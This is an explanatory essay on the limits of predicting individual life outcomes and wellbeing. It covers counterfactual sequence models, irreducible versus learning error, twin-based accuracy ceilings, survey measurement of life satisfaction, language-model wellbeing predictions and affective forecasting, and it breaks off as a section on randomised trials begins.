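A model that can generate the rest of a user's life history can generate one version in which they quit their job and another in which they stay. The difference between the two looks like a forecast of the effect of quitting. Cabezas and Montorsi (2025), in *Life Sequence Transformer*, trained a model on 1.65 million Italian work histories and describe such alternatives as counterfactuals that need no separate control group. Liu and colleagues also promote LifeSentence as a tool for exploring what-if questions.

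The trouble is that these models learned from people who chose what to do. Let H be a person's recorded history, A the action (1 for quitting, 0 for staying) and Y their later life satisfaction. A model that has learned its data perfectly generates lives whose average difference is

E[Y | H, A = 1] − E[Y | H, A = 0].

This compares people who quit with other people who stayed. The average effect for people with history H is

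E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same person's satisfaction after quitting and after staying. The two expressions are equal if, among people with identical records, those who quit and those who stay would have fared equally well under the same choice.

Suppose 1,000 workers have identical records, but half have savings that the records omit. Those with savings would score 8 for happiness if they stayed in their jobs and 7 if they quit. Those without would score 5 if they stayed and 4 if they quit. Quitting lowers everyone's score by one point. But 80 per cent of the workers with savings quit, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so those who quit score 6.4 on average and those who stay score 5.6. A perfectly trained model would generate happier lives for workers who quit than for those who stay, and an adviser who relied on it would recommend quitting, which harms every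 one of these workers. Training on millions more people would not help, because their records would also omit savings.

Long histories leave fewer gaps than a short survey does, and adding bank records would solve the problem in the example. But people often quit, marry or move for reasons that aren't in any register, such as a quarrel with a manager or a private doubt about a partner.

Cabezas and Montorsi tested their model by checking whether the lives it generated reproduced effects that economists had already studied. The table shows some of the results.

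| Effect | Estimate from real records | Estimate from generated lives |
|---|---|---|
| Motherhood on earnings, first 3 years | −25% | −23% |
| Motherhood on earnings, first 10 years | −11% | −13% |
| Being over 40 at job loss on time receiving a benefit, workers within 1 year of 40 | 4.2 months | 0.2 months |
| The same, workers within 12 years of 40 | 8.3 months | 8.9 months |
| January instead of December birth on retirement age, history cut 1 year before retirement | 7.5 months | 9.1 months |
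| The same, history cut 4 years before | 7.5 months | 11.0 months |

The close match between the figures for motherhood is weak evidence that the model can forecast effects. A model that copies the patterns in a set of records will reproduce any figure researchers calculate from those patterns, whether or not the figure measures a real effect. If the economists' method is biased, the model's figures can have the same bias.

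Under Italian law, workers who lost their jobs when a firm closed received benefits for longer if they were over 40. Workers just below and just above that age are otherwise much alike, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rule. That effect was almost entirely absent from the generated lives, probably because fewer than 1 per cent of the histories included the benefit. Estimates from the generated and real lives agree over the wider age range, but that comparison mixes the effect of the rule with a general rise in benefit duration with age, which the model had learned.

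The retirement results depended on where the researchers cut the history, although the cutoff point should not change the effect of a person's birth month. Cabezas and Montorsi ask what a counterfactual for a life sequence is. A more basic problem for long counterfactual histories is that the model often fails to produce valid sequences. When it continued histories past the last year of its training data, many began to break the required format after seven or eight years, for instance with events that overlapped impossibly. Only 5 per cent were still valid after 20 years.

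Liu and colleagues gave LifeSentence a person's history up to about age 25 and one event near age 65, and had it fill in the four decades between. If a user supplied a happy retirement as the endpoint, the model would generate a life typical of people who reach one, but copying those people's choices might not bring the user the same result.

Even if a sequence model learned from a randomised trial, comparing one generated life with an action and one without it would not give the action's effect on that person, because the two lives could also differ by chance. One might contain a divorce and the other a promotion. Averaging thousands of pairs would remove that noise, but it would give the average effect for people with the same history. Even ideal trial data can usually only place bounds on the effect for one of them.

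## Why the errors remain and whether better models could remove them

The contests and the sequence models left most of the differences between people unexplained. Whether better models could explain more depends on where the error comes from. A more capable AI could find any patterns that current models miss in the data, but if the data don't contain what made people's lives diverge, no model can recover it from the data.

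### Splitting the error in two

Let X be a person's recorded data, Y the outcome and f̂(X) a model's forecast. The best possible forecast from X is E[Y | X], the average outcome of everyone with the same data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the published version of their 2023 working paper, split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

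E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term on the right is irreducible error, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is learning error, which does.

Suppose a population consists of four people, and a model forecasts how they rate their lives knowing only whether each has a job. Ann and Ben have jobs and rate their lives at 8 and 6. Cat and Dan have none and rate theirs at 5 and 3. The best forecasts are the average of each pair, 7 for people with jobs and 4 for people without, but the model forecasts 6 and 5. Its squared errors are 4, 0, 0 and 4, an average of 2. Half of that is irreducible error, because each person's rating is 1 point away from their pair's average. The other half is learning error, because each forecast is also 1 point away from that average. Forecasting 7 and 4 would raise the model's R² from 0.38 to 0.69, the highest any model could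 reach with these data.

The flawed model was exactly right about Ben and Cat, although its rule was wrong for both. The split describes averages over many people, so it is hard to tell which kind of error caused any single miss.

### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues went back to families in the study used for the Fragile Families Challenge to find out what the models had missed. A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose many of the children because their grades at 15 were far above or below the forecast of the Challenge's best model, and added some whose grades it had predicted accurately. The interviewer who led each conversation knew neither the forecast nor the grades, so could not steer the family towards an explanation. A second interviewer knew the grades and asked follow-up questions at the end.

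One of the children, whom the researchers call Bella, had parents with steady jobs who married soon after her birth. Salganik and Edin report that the model forecast a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that her actual average was 1.50. After the last survey available to the model, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

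Charles attended an online school. He usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him, and mostly did well. But in the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had forecast a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from working in the basement, and he said he got As in the years that followed. A single term was a poor measure of how Charles was doing at school, so the error would have been smaller if the survey had averaged his grades over several years.

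Lundberg and colleagues identified three sources of irreducible error. The first is events after the data end, like those in Bella's and Charles's lives. The second is facts that a survey could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in some illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey didn't record this support, and Lola's average was 3.75, above the forecast of 3.04. The third is crude measurement. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described a mother who fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. Children with much milder troubles would have given the same survey answer. Hennessey's average was 1.25, below the forecast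 of 2.71.

The interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. A helpful neighbour mattered a great deal to Lola, but asking about neighbours might reveal little about most other children.

These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how much of the error is irreducible. The families were explaining their lives with hindsight, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. Almost certainly no two children in the study gave identical answers to nearly 13,000 questions, so nobody can observe how much outcomes differ among children with identical answers. Some of the error in Bella's prediction may have been learning error, if her early data contained a warning sign that the model failed to use. There can also be early signs of later events. Her father's medical records might have shown that he was at risk, whereas no record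 from age 9 could have pointed to Charles's term in the basement.

### Too many variables for too few families

Learning error is also likely to be large in a study like this one. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. A model must therefore generalise from children who are similar in some respects and different in others, and it must also learn which respects matter.

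Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who simplifies the task by picking 1,000 variables and considering only their separate effects and their effects in pairs. That still leaves 1,000 + (1,000 × 999)/2 = 500,500 numbers to estimate. The Challenge had 2,121 training families, so the model would have to estimate about 236 numbers per family. Machine learning can set most of them to zero, but there are too few families to determine reliably which ones should be zero.

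Collecting more data does not always help. Adding more families to the data reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the best rule becomes harder to find. The interviews suggested that accurate forecasts would need even more variables. For example, one young man had a wealthy family in another state who mentored him, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement so he could pursue his interest in fitness.

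Researchers could resolve this if they knew from outside the data which few variables matter, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows this about the course of people's lives. They expect better forecasts mainly for outcomes that can be predicted well from an earlier measurement of the same outcome, and for forecasts that look only a short time ahead, such as a day.

Learning error should be smaller when a model has millions of people to learn from. In PreFer, the best register model's scores levelled off, which suggests that missing information was the bigger obstacle, at least for the methods the teams tried.

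### What "irreducible" leaves open

Calling forecast errors "irreducible" can be misleading. Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome that is hard to forecast from one set of information may be easy to forecast from another. They worry that readers will conclude that lives are inherently unpredictable and that forecasts will never be good enough to help prevent bad outcomes.

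Yan and Rahal divide error more finely. Some comes from an imperfect model, some from badly measured outcomes, and some from missing or badly measured inputs. Researchers could in principle eliminate all of these, but aleatoric error, the randomness that no data could capture, would remain. Nobody can measure that randomness directly, so on this view nobody can ever know how accurate predictions would be with a perfect model and perfect data.

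The two teams largely agree on definitions. Lundberg and colleagues also hold that irreducible error depends on the chosen variables and outcome, and that changing the task can reduce it. In medicine, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) similarly argues that a patient belongs to countless groups at once, and that the patient's "individual risk" changes with the predictors that define the group. If so, a better model has no single true risk to discover.

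*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes error that more of the same data would remove, error that only richer data would remove, and error due to pure chance. Lundberg and colleagues' irreducible error includes the last two. A forecaster deciding whether to collect more data needs to know how much of each there is, but the Challenge's scores don't separate them.

Researchers disagree mainly about how accurate forecasts can become. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal for forecasts based on long-running surveys. Yan and Rahal write that newer sources, such as administrative records and children's essays, are beginning to allow high accuracy, and they cite life2vec as an example. But life2vec forecast deaths about as well as the Challenge's best entry forecast grades, so it supports their claim less than it appears to. The evidence fits the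 narrower conclusion of *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that the Challenge does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable, but does support expecting poor forecasts from the data that are typically available.

Yan and Rahal are right that nobody can establish a ceiling on forecast accuracy for every possible set of information. But researchers can estimate one under stated assumptions, which gives some idea of how much forecasts could improve.

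### Chance in conception

PreFer's organisers estimated a ceiling on predictive accuracy by simulating lives in which they knew everything relevant except how chance events would turn out. Sivak and colleagues based their simulated people on 1,231 women in the Dutch survey, and kept each woman's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she intended to have a child within three years. Women who had a partner and intended to have a child tried to conceive continuously. Their chance of conceiving each month depended on their age and a randomly assigned level of fertility. Chance also decided whether each pregnancy ended in a live birth. Women without partners had no children, and women who had a partner but didn't intend to have a child had one only if contraception failed.

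The organisers then trained a simple regression on these simulated lives, using age, partnership and intention as predictors. Among women who were alike in all three, outcomes differed only by luck, so the regression's score was an estimate of the best score anyone could achieve.

For the survey, the ceiling was an F1 of 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best real model scored 0.76, so on these figures luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score. To reach the ceiling, the model would have to identify between 83 and 99 per cent of the people who had a child, up from 66 per cent, without its predictions of who would have a child becoming less accurate. Over all the rounds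 of the survey contest, teams raised the share of parents identified by only 8 percentage points.

Some assumptions make the ceiling too high. The simulated women never change their minds, lose a partner or put off trying to conceive, whereas real people do, often because of an unforeseen layoff or illness. Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. The simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as luck, although genetic or medical data might predict some of them. Sivak and colleagues judge that, overall, their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low.

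The estimate therefore supports Yan and Rahal in one respect, since a good fertility test would add to the information set and raise the ceiling on accuracy. But some of the necessary data, such as what happens to individual cells in a particular month, will probably never be available, so the resulting error may remain even if it is reducible in theory.

### What identical twins share

Identical twins show a different kind of limit on forecasts, which applies to wellbeing measures as well as to events. Twins raised together have essentially the same genes, parents and childhood home. A model that receives only these facts must give both twins the same forecast, so it can't account for any difference between them.

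Let S be everything the twins share, and Y₁ and Y₂ their outcomes. Then

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | S)].

The first term on the right is the variation that a perfect model could forecast from S. The second is any tendency of the twins to fare alike for reasons outside S, for instance because one finds the other a job. If this second term is zero or positive, dividing by the total variance shows that the best possible R² from shared facts can't exceed the twins' correlation. (Using one twin's outcome to forecast the other's would give only the square of the correlation, because each twin's outcome also reflects that twin's own luck.)

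The table shows ceilings calculated from recent twin correlations. The last column shows how much smaller the typical error could be than the error from guessing the average.

| Outcome | Identical-twin correlation, and ceiling on R² | Largest possible cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Years or level of education, Norway | 0.71 | 46% |
| Earnings of steadily employed adults, United States | about 0.62 | 38% |
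| Rating of own life, Norwegians aged about 15 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Life satisfaction, Norwegians aged 50 to 65 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Rating of own life, Norwegians aged about 20 | 0.28 | 15% |
| Any recorded employment over about five years, United States | about 0.20 | 11% |

The education figure comes from Norwegian population registers, in *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*. The figure is similar across a wider set of countries. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled 28 groups of twins from 16 countries and attributed 43 per cent of the variation to genes and 31 per cent to the environment that twins share, which implies a correlation of about 0.74 between identical twins.

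The American figures are less direct, because the records don't show which twins are identical. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between the earnings of same-sex twins, about 59 per cent of whom were identical. Their estimate of the genetic share of earnings implies a correlation of about 0.62 for identical twins. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for whether a person had any recorded job. Genes and upbringing would therefore do little to help even a perfect model predict whether someone will be out of work.

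The limit on how well models can predict wellbeing measures is also low. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* (Røysamb, Nes and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,516 middle-aged twins and found a correlation of 0.31 between the life satisfaction of identical twins. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence and Its Relationship with Life Events* (Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen, 2026) asked younger twins to rate their lives on a ladder from worst to best possible. Identical twins gave similar answers in their mid-teens but much less similar ones around age 20. Many would have left home by then, though Skaug and colleagues can't rule out that differences between the survey rounds caused the drop in similarity.

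This argument has several limits. Noise in a survey score lowers the correlation between twins, so a less noisy measure would have a higher ceiling. The ceilings also depend on the population and the measurement. Card and colleagues averaged earnings over several years, and the ceiling for a single year would probably be lower. Twins who influence each other raise the correlation above the true ceiling. Card and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of same-sex twin pairs had worked for the same firm, twice the share among other same-sex siblings. Twins who deliberately take different paths lower the correlation, possibly below the true ceiling.

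The twin ceiling applies only to what twins share. A model that knows a person's own job, health, marriage or previous answers can exceed it. In Røysamb and colleagues' data, detailed personality scores accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, slightly more than the ceiling of 31 per cent. This was not a forecast, because the twins gave both sets of answers in the same survey, and scores for depression and positive emotions overlap with satisfaction. The ceiling seriously limits forecasts made at birth, but for an adult seeking advice it mainly shows that a complete genome and a full account of their childhood would not be enough to forecast their welfare well.

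### What a more capable AI could change

AI has improved so quickly that past contest scores may be a poor guide to what future models can do. A more capable model could certainly reduce learning error. When the dataset is small, it might also draw on general knowledge about lives that Lundberg and colleagues could not find among human experts. PreFer offers little evidence that better methods would predict much more accurately from the same records, but the language model one team adapted for it was small.

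A more capable AI could also use more information. It could read doctors' notes and letters that researchers have never turned into variables, or interview a person at length. A conversation with Hennessey at age 9 might have revealed the fights that her survey answer did not show. Such information would reduce some of the error that no model can eliminate with the existing data.

No model can use events that have not happened, except through signs of them that already exist. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) applies a classical result, Fano's inequality, to show that each information set and horizon puts a floor under the error of every method. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of 16 occupations in ten years' time. That is 4 bits of uncertainty, since 2⁴ = 16. If everything known about the person today removes 1 bit, any method will name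 the wrong occupation with a probability of at least

(4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

A more capable model that receives the same information faces the same floor.

Many events do have warning signs. A firm runs short of cash before it lays people off, and heart disease often shows up in tests before it kills. This is a good reason to expect better forecasts over short periods. Over longer periods, the AI would need detailed data about everyone whose troubles might affect the user, and many of those troubles would not have begun when it made the forecast. To forecast Bella's grades, it would have needed to foresee both her father's death and her mother's reaction to it.

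AI models have recently lengthened the horizon over which hurricane forecasts are useful, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that research on the limits of weather forecasting could inform research on lives. But useful forecasts of a hurricane's path still extend only days ahead, even though weather forecasters have several advantages over researchers who predict lives. Satellites, aircraft and weather stations measure the atmosphere continually, whereas the Fragile Families researchers surveyed each family in five waves between the child's birth and age 9. Physicists also know the equations that govern moving air and water, while no one has equations that describe how a marriage will develop. Weather forecasters find out within days how wrong they were, but a six-year forecast of a child's grades takes six years to check, and schools may have changed by then.

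The ceilings and floors described so far apply to outcome forecasts. An unforeseen event causes less error in an effect forecast if it would have happened, and hurt as much, whichever option the person chose. Suppose a tutor would have raised Bella's average by 0.3 points, and her father's death lowered it by 1.5 points with or without a tutor. Nobody could have forecast her grades, but a forecast that the tutor would add 0.3 points would still have been right. If grief had made the tutoring useless, both forecasts would have been wrong.

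But learning error is harder to reduce when a model forecasts the effects of actions. A hurricane model can learn from the path each storm took, but nobody can observe a tutor's effect on Bella.

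## How well wellbeing itself can be predicted

Forecasting a person's wellbeing requires predicting how they will react to events as well as which events will happen. A year after losing the same job, one person may be miserable and another relieved. Researchers who study this part of the problem forecast measures of wellbeing, most often life satisfaction, instead of events.

### Measuring life satisfaction and mood

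Most surveys measure life satisfaction with a single question. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?", and people answer from 1 to 10. Other researchers ask people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, or use the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which combines responses to five statements.

Mood changes through the day, so measuring it requires other methods, which *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being* describes. In experience sampling, people report their feelings at moments spread over the day. In the day reconstruction method, they recall a day and rate how they felt during each activity. Mood and satisfaction can differ. For example, a trainee surgeon may feel tense and tired for most of the day and still rate her life at 9. Long-running surveys mostly include the satisfaction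 question, so most of the evidence is about satisfaction.

A passing mood or a wish to look cheerful can make single answers about wellbeing noisy. Suppose each answer Y is the sum of a person's steady level T and noise that is unrelated to T and to the noise in other answers. The correlation between two answers given a short time apart is then Var(T)/Var(Y). This is also the highest R² any model can reach when forecasting one answer, unless it can foresee the noise. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, take this correlation to be 0.59. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites a higher estimate of 0.72, Lucas and Donnellan's average across four national surveys. On these figures, 28 to 41 per cent of the variation in single answers is noise.

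### How long a score lasts

Fujita and Diener (2005), in *Life Satisfaction Set Point*, followed 3,608 Germans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 every year from 1984 to 2000. The more years separated two answers, the more weakly they correlated. The correlations in the table come from the curve they fitted to all 136 pairs of years. Squaring each correlation gives the R² of a forecast that uses only the earlier answer.

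| Years between answers | Correlation | R² from the earlier answer alone | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 6% |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 3% |

Noise lowers the correlation in every row, but it can't explain the decline from one row to the next. After correcting for noise, Fujita and Diener estimated that the correlation starts at 0.79 and falls to 0.34 after 16 years, so people's satisfaction does drift. Between the first five years and the last five, satisfaction changed significantly for 24 per cent of the sample, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. It fell for nearly three times as many people as it rose for, and the average change among those who changed was 2.2 points. The sample included only people who answered every year for 17 years, and their lives may have been steadier than most.

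Averaging several answers makes forecasts look much better. The average of the first five years correlated at 0.51 with the average of the last five, an R² of 0.26. Two single answers the same 12 years apart would give an R² of about 0.09. Asking more questions on one occasion also helps. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, the five-statement scale correlated at 0.66 with itself six years later, and each statement alone had a lower correlation. A published R² for wellbeing therefore depends heavily on how many answers the researchers combined into the outcome.

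### Explaining today's score with today's data

Oparina and colleagues analysed answers from more than a million people in three large surveys, one each in Germany, Britain and the United States. They compared ordinary regression with more flexible methods, of which gradient boosting, an ensemble of decision trees, did best. They first used a standard set of facts, such as age, income, health, marriage and work, and then nearly everything in the survey except questions on mental health or wellbeing. This larger set had about 450 variables in Germany and Britain and 67 in the United States. The table gives the R² for people whose data were not used to fit the models.

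| Survey | Standard facts, regression | Standard facts, boosting | All variables, regression | All variables, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Britain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Adding variables improved predictions far more than using better methods did, as in the contests. The strongest predictors were close relationships and health, especially whether health limited what people could do. Personality also mattered in Germany and Britain, where people who worried a lot tended to have low satisfaction. In the United States, household income and being able to pay for healthcare ranked high, though much of that difference between countries disappeared when the researchers used the same variables for each country.

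Oparina and colleagues conclude that an R² of about 0.3 is the most that current surveys allow. This is roughly half the maximum that noise in the answers would permit, or about two-fifths using the higher estimate of reliability. More recent studies give similar or lower figures. *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* (2026) reached 0.36 when predicting life satisfaction among 23,568 people whose children had left home. *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity as predictors* (2026) tested six algorithms on about 1,500 adults, and ordinary regression did best, with an R² of 0.13.

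Some studies seem far more successful because they sort people into categories. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of rare and common categories with equal weight, was only 73 per cent.

The models used facts from the same survey round as the satisfaction score, so these results don't measure foresight. A person having a bad week may report both more worry and less satisfaction, which makes worry look more informative than it would be a year ahead. In Fujita and Diener's German sample, a person's answer to the satisfaction question one year earlier gave an R² of 0.29 on its own, almost as high as the R² from about 450 facts collected in the same round as the score.

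### Forecasting a later score

Predictions of wellbeing are less accurate when they can use only information collected beforehand. *Does childhood predict adult life satisfaction?* (Frijters, Johnston and Shields, 2014) used two British studies that followed people from childhood. Everything recorded up to age 16 accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in average adult life satisfaction. Adding facts about their adult lives raised this to 15.6 per cent, and adding their satisfaction scores from much earlier raised it to 35.5 per cent.

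*Building machine learning prediction models for well-being* (Pelt, Habets and colleagues, 2024) reported better predictions in a sample of 1,404 Dutch twins and relatives. Questionnaires from age 3 gave an R² of 0.03 for adult wellbeing, those from age 12 gave 0.08, and those from age 16 gave 0.23. All the childhood and adolescent questionnaires together gave 0.27. The outcome measure had unusually little noise because it combined three wellbeing scales over up to three survey rounds. Most people were still in their twenties at the last round. Genetic scores predicted nothing in people whose data had not been used to train the model, and neighbourhood records gave an R² of 0.05.

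The same researchers also report an R² of 0.70 for a model that used adult questionnaires from the same rounds that supplied the outcome. They had removed direct questions about wellbeing but kept ones about optimism, loneliness and feeling worthless. Results held up when they removed all the mental health questions, so overlap in wording doesn't fully explain the figure. Still, it mostly reflects how well a person's other answers match their wellbeing over the same years. Pelt and colleagues cite another study with an R² of 0.70 to 0.80 over one year. A single satisfaction question is too noisy to be predicted that well, so the outcome must have been a more reliable measure. A well-measured score may be quite predictable over a year, probably because it usually changes little.

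Forecasting a change in the score is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether life will get better or worse, but it is harder because a model can't rely on the tendency of happy people to stay happy. *A model to forecast the two-year variation of subjective wellbeing* used health, social and financial data to forecast how older people's scores would change over two years, and reported that its models' performance was limited.

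### Language models

Language models learn from many written accounts of what makes people happy, so they might predict satisfaction without training on any survey. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four models profiles of 64,000 people from 64 countries. On a 10-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a regression trained on real answers. The models overestimated the harm of unemployment and poor health and underestimated the importance of income and a sense of freedom. Their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may do better.

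In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people. Within income groups, the standard deviation was 2.17 points for people's real answers, 0.86 to 1.02 for the predictions of five models, and 1.64 for those of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A narrow spread can be correct, because even the best possible forecasts vary less than the outcome. Their variance is R² times the outcome's, so with an R² of 0.30 their standard deviation should be only 55 per cent of the real one. The predictions of the trained regressions in Powdthavee's study also varied less than the real scores. Gemini's wide spread would be right only if its R² were about 0.57, and its predictions may instead have exaggerated how much people's lives differ. The other five models' spreads would be right for an R² between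 0.16 and 0.22. The spread alone doesn't show whether the models gave the right scores to the right people.

Powdthavee also ran a test that resembles an effect forecast. He took 2,000 profiles, varied only the income step, from 1 to 10, and had Claude Sonnet 5 predict satisfaction each time. Each extra step raised the prediction by 0.15 points. But the survey recorded each person once, so it can't be used to determine whether people become more satisfied when they move up a step. The model may have learned only that richer people report higher satisfaction, some of which comes from their health or marriages.

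Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models forecast people's later mental states. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (2026) used phone data to forecast the severity of mental health symptoms. Without examples, one small model put everyone in the "normal" category, scoring 55 per cent accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.18. When it was given similar past cases, its macro F1 rose to 0.40. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), language models were good at rating a writer's present mood from a text, but a simpler network that used recent mood scores was better at forecasting how the mood would change, and the text added little. Neither study forecast life satisfaction, and LifeSentence's estimates of it were not forecasts, so there is still little evidence on how well language models can predict life satisfaction years ahead.

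### People's forecasts of their own wellbeing

Many experiments have found that people overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect them, even though they know things about themselves that no survey contains. Psychologists call this the impact bias. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, both psychologists, made people's predictions of their own feelings a field of research, which they call affective forecasting. In a 1998 experiment, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors to forecast how happy they would be in the years after winning or failing to win tenure, then compared the forecasts with reports from former assistant professors who had been through the decision. The forecasters expected a lasting difference in happiness that the former assistant professors' reports did not show.

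Critics of such experiments point out that when the forecasters and the people who lived through the event are different people, some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. They also point out that asking about an event draws attention to it. Someone asked to imagine life after failing to win tenure thinks about tenure, but in real life they would also think about their children and the weekend.

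*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) avoided both problems. It used more than 180,000 yearly reports from 1991 to 2004, in which participants in the German panel said how satisfied they were and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, with no mention of any event. The study took the forecasts people made just after marrying, losing a spouse, losing a job or becoming disabled, and compared the expected long-term impact of the event with the actual one.

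Recently widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points on the 0-to-10 scale. People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, and the newly married were too optimistic. The errors were in the same direction and about as large among people who were still widowed, disabled or married five years later, though not among those who stayed unemployed. So although misjudging later events, such as the chance of finding a new partner, could explain some of the errors, people also seem to have underestimated how far they would get used to their new lives.

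Odermatt and Stutzer describe this with a number α between 0 and 1. For someone whose circumstances stay the same,

forecast = (1 − α) × later satisfaction + α × satisfaction judged by today's feelings.

Suppose a widow rates her life at 4 now and will rate it at 7 in five years. She forecasts 7 if α = 0, 4 if α = 1, and 6.1 if α = 0.3. The published version, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), adds separation and divorce but finds signs of unforeseen adaptation only after the original four events.

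An adviser could correct an average bias like this by adding 0.63 points to each widow's forecast, but this wouldn't account for the differences between widows obscured by the average. These forecasts were also made after the event, so they don't measure how well people predict their satisfaction while still deciding whether to marry.

### Getting used to things

Adaptation is a partial or complete return to an earlier level of wellbeing after an event. In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill", meaning that good and bad events change their happiness only temporarily. The early evidence came from tiny samples surveyed once. Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that adaptation depends on the event.

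Unemployment is the clearest exception to the treadmill, since people who stay out of work recover little of their satisfaction. Satisfaction rises before a marriage and falls after it, although Stutzer and Frey found that married people kept some of the gain. Researchers disagree about widowhood. Odermatt and Stutzer cite studies in which the large fall in satisfaction disappeared within two or three years, while Fujita and Diener cite one in which people had not fully recovered after several years.

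The estimated effect of an action also depends on the comparison group. *Trajectories of life satisfaction before, upon, and after divorce* matched people who divorced with similar people who stayed married. Satisfaction also declined gradually among those who stayed married, so divorce could not account for the whole decline among those who divorced. Changes in satisfaction varied more among the divorced, and their fixed characteristics explained only a little of that variation. The average trajectory is therefore a poor guide to how divorce will affect a particular person.

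A forecaster who ignores adaptation will overestimate many long-term effects. Suppose moving to a new city raises satisfaction by 1 point at first, and the gain halves each year. The gain will be 0.7 points after six months and 0.03 after five years. If a different change brings a lasting gain of 0.7 points, the two changes will look identical at six months, when Levitt's study of coin tosses ended. Assuming that everyone adapts would be just as bad, because it would make long unemployment look harmless.

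### When the person's values change

When a person's wellbeing score recovers, they may feel better, or they may now judge their life by different standards. Odermatt and Stutzer treat adaptation as a change in preferences, and count a forecast based on today's preferences as a mistake. That seems right for someone who will soon stop missing a bigger flat, but less obviously right when an action changes what a person cares about most.

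Suppose a musician is considering a job in a bank. If she takes it, she will come to care about money and security and lose interest in music. The table shows how satisfied she would be with each life under each set of values.

| | By her values as a musician | By her values as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Stays a musician | 7 | 4 |
| Joins the bank | 3 | 8 |

Whichever life she chooses, she will later be glad she chose it. A survey ten years on would record a 7 if she stayed and an 8 if she left for the bank, so a model that forecast both scores perfectly would rank the bank higher. By the values she has now, staying rates a 7 and leaving a 3, so she should stay. The rankings differ even though the forecasts are correct, because a later survey always uses the standards she holds by then.

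One reason for that choice is that the later self has to live the life. But if the later self always decides, an action could count as a benefit just because it made someone easier to please, for example by wearing down their ambitions. If the earlier self decides instead, people are bound by values they are likely to outgrow, as a 15-year-old's often are. A hedonist would set both verdicts aside and compare how pleasant the two lives would be. An objective list theorist might say that giving up music is a loss even if she never misses it. More accurate forecasts would fill in the numbers in the table, but she would still have to decide which column to use.

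## What long-running trials reveal about effects on individuals

A table could show both of the musician's lives only because she is fictional. A real musician lives only one, so researchers need a substitute for the other.

A person's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened to her otherwise, because people change anyway. Many boys who get into trouble at 12 grow out of it, so a counselling programme could seem to work on them even if it did nothing. Other people are also a poor guide if they had reasons to choose differently, as the workers with unrecorded savings did. Randomly assigning people to two groups deals with both problems, because the groups then differ beforehand only by luck, which matters less as the groups get larger.

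With Y(1) and Y(0) again standing for a person's outcomes with and without the action, the average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

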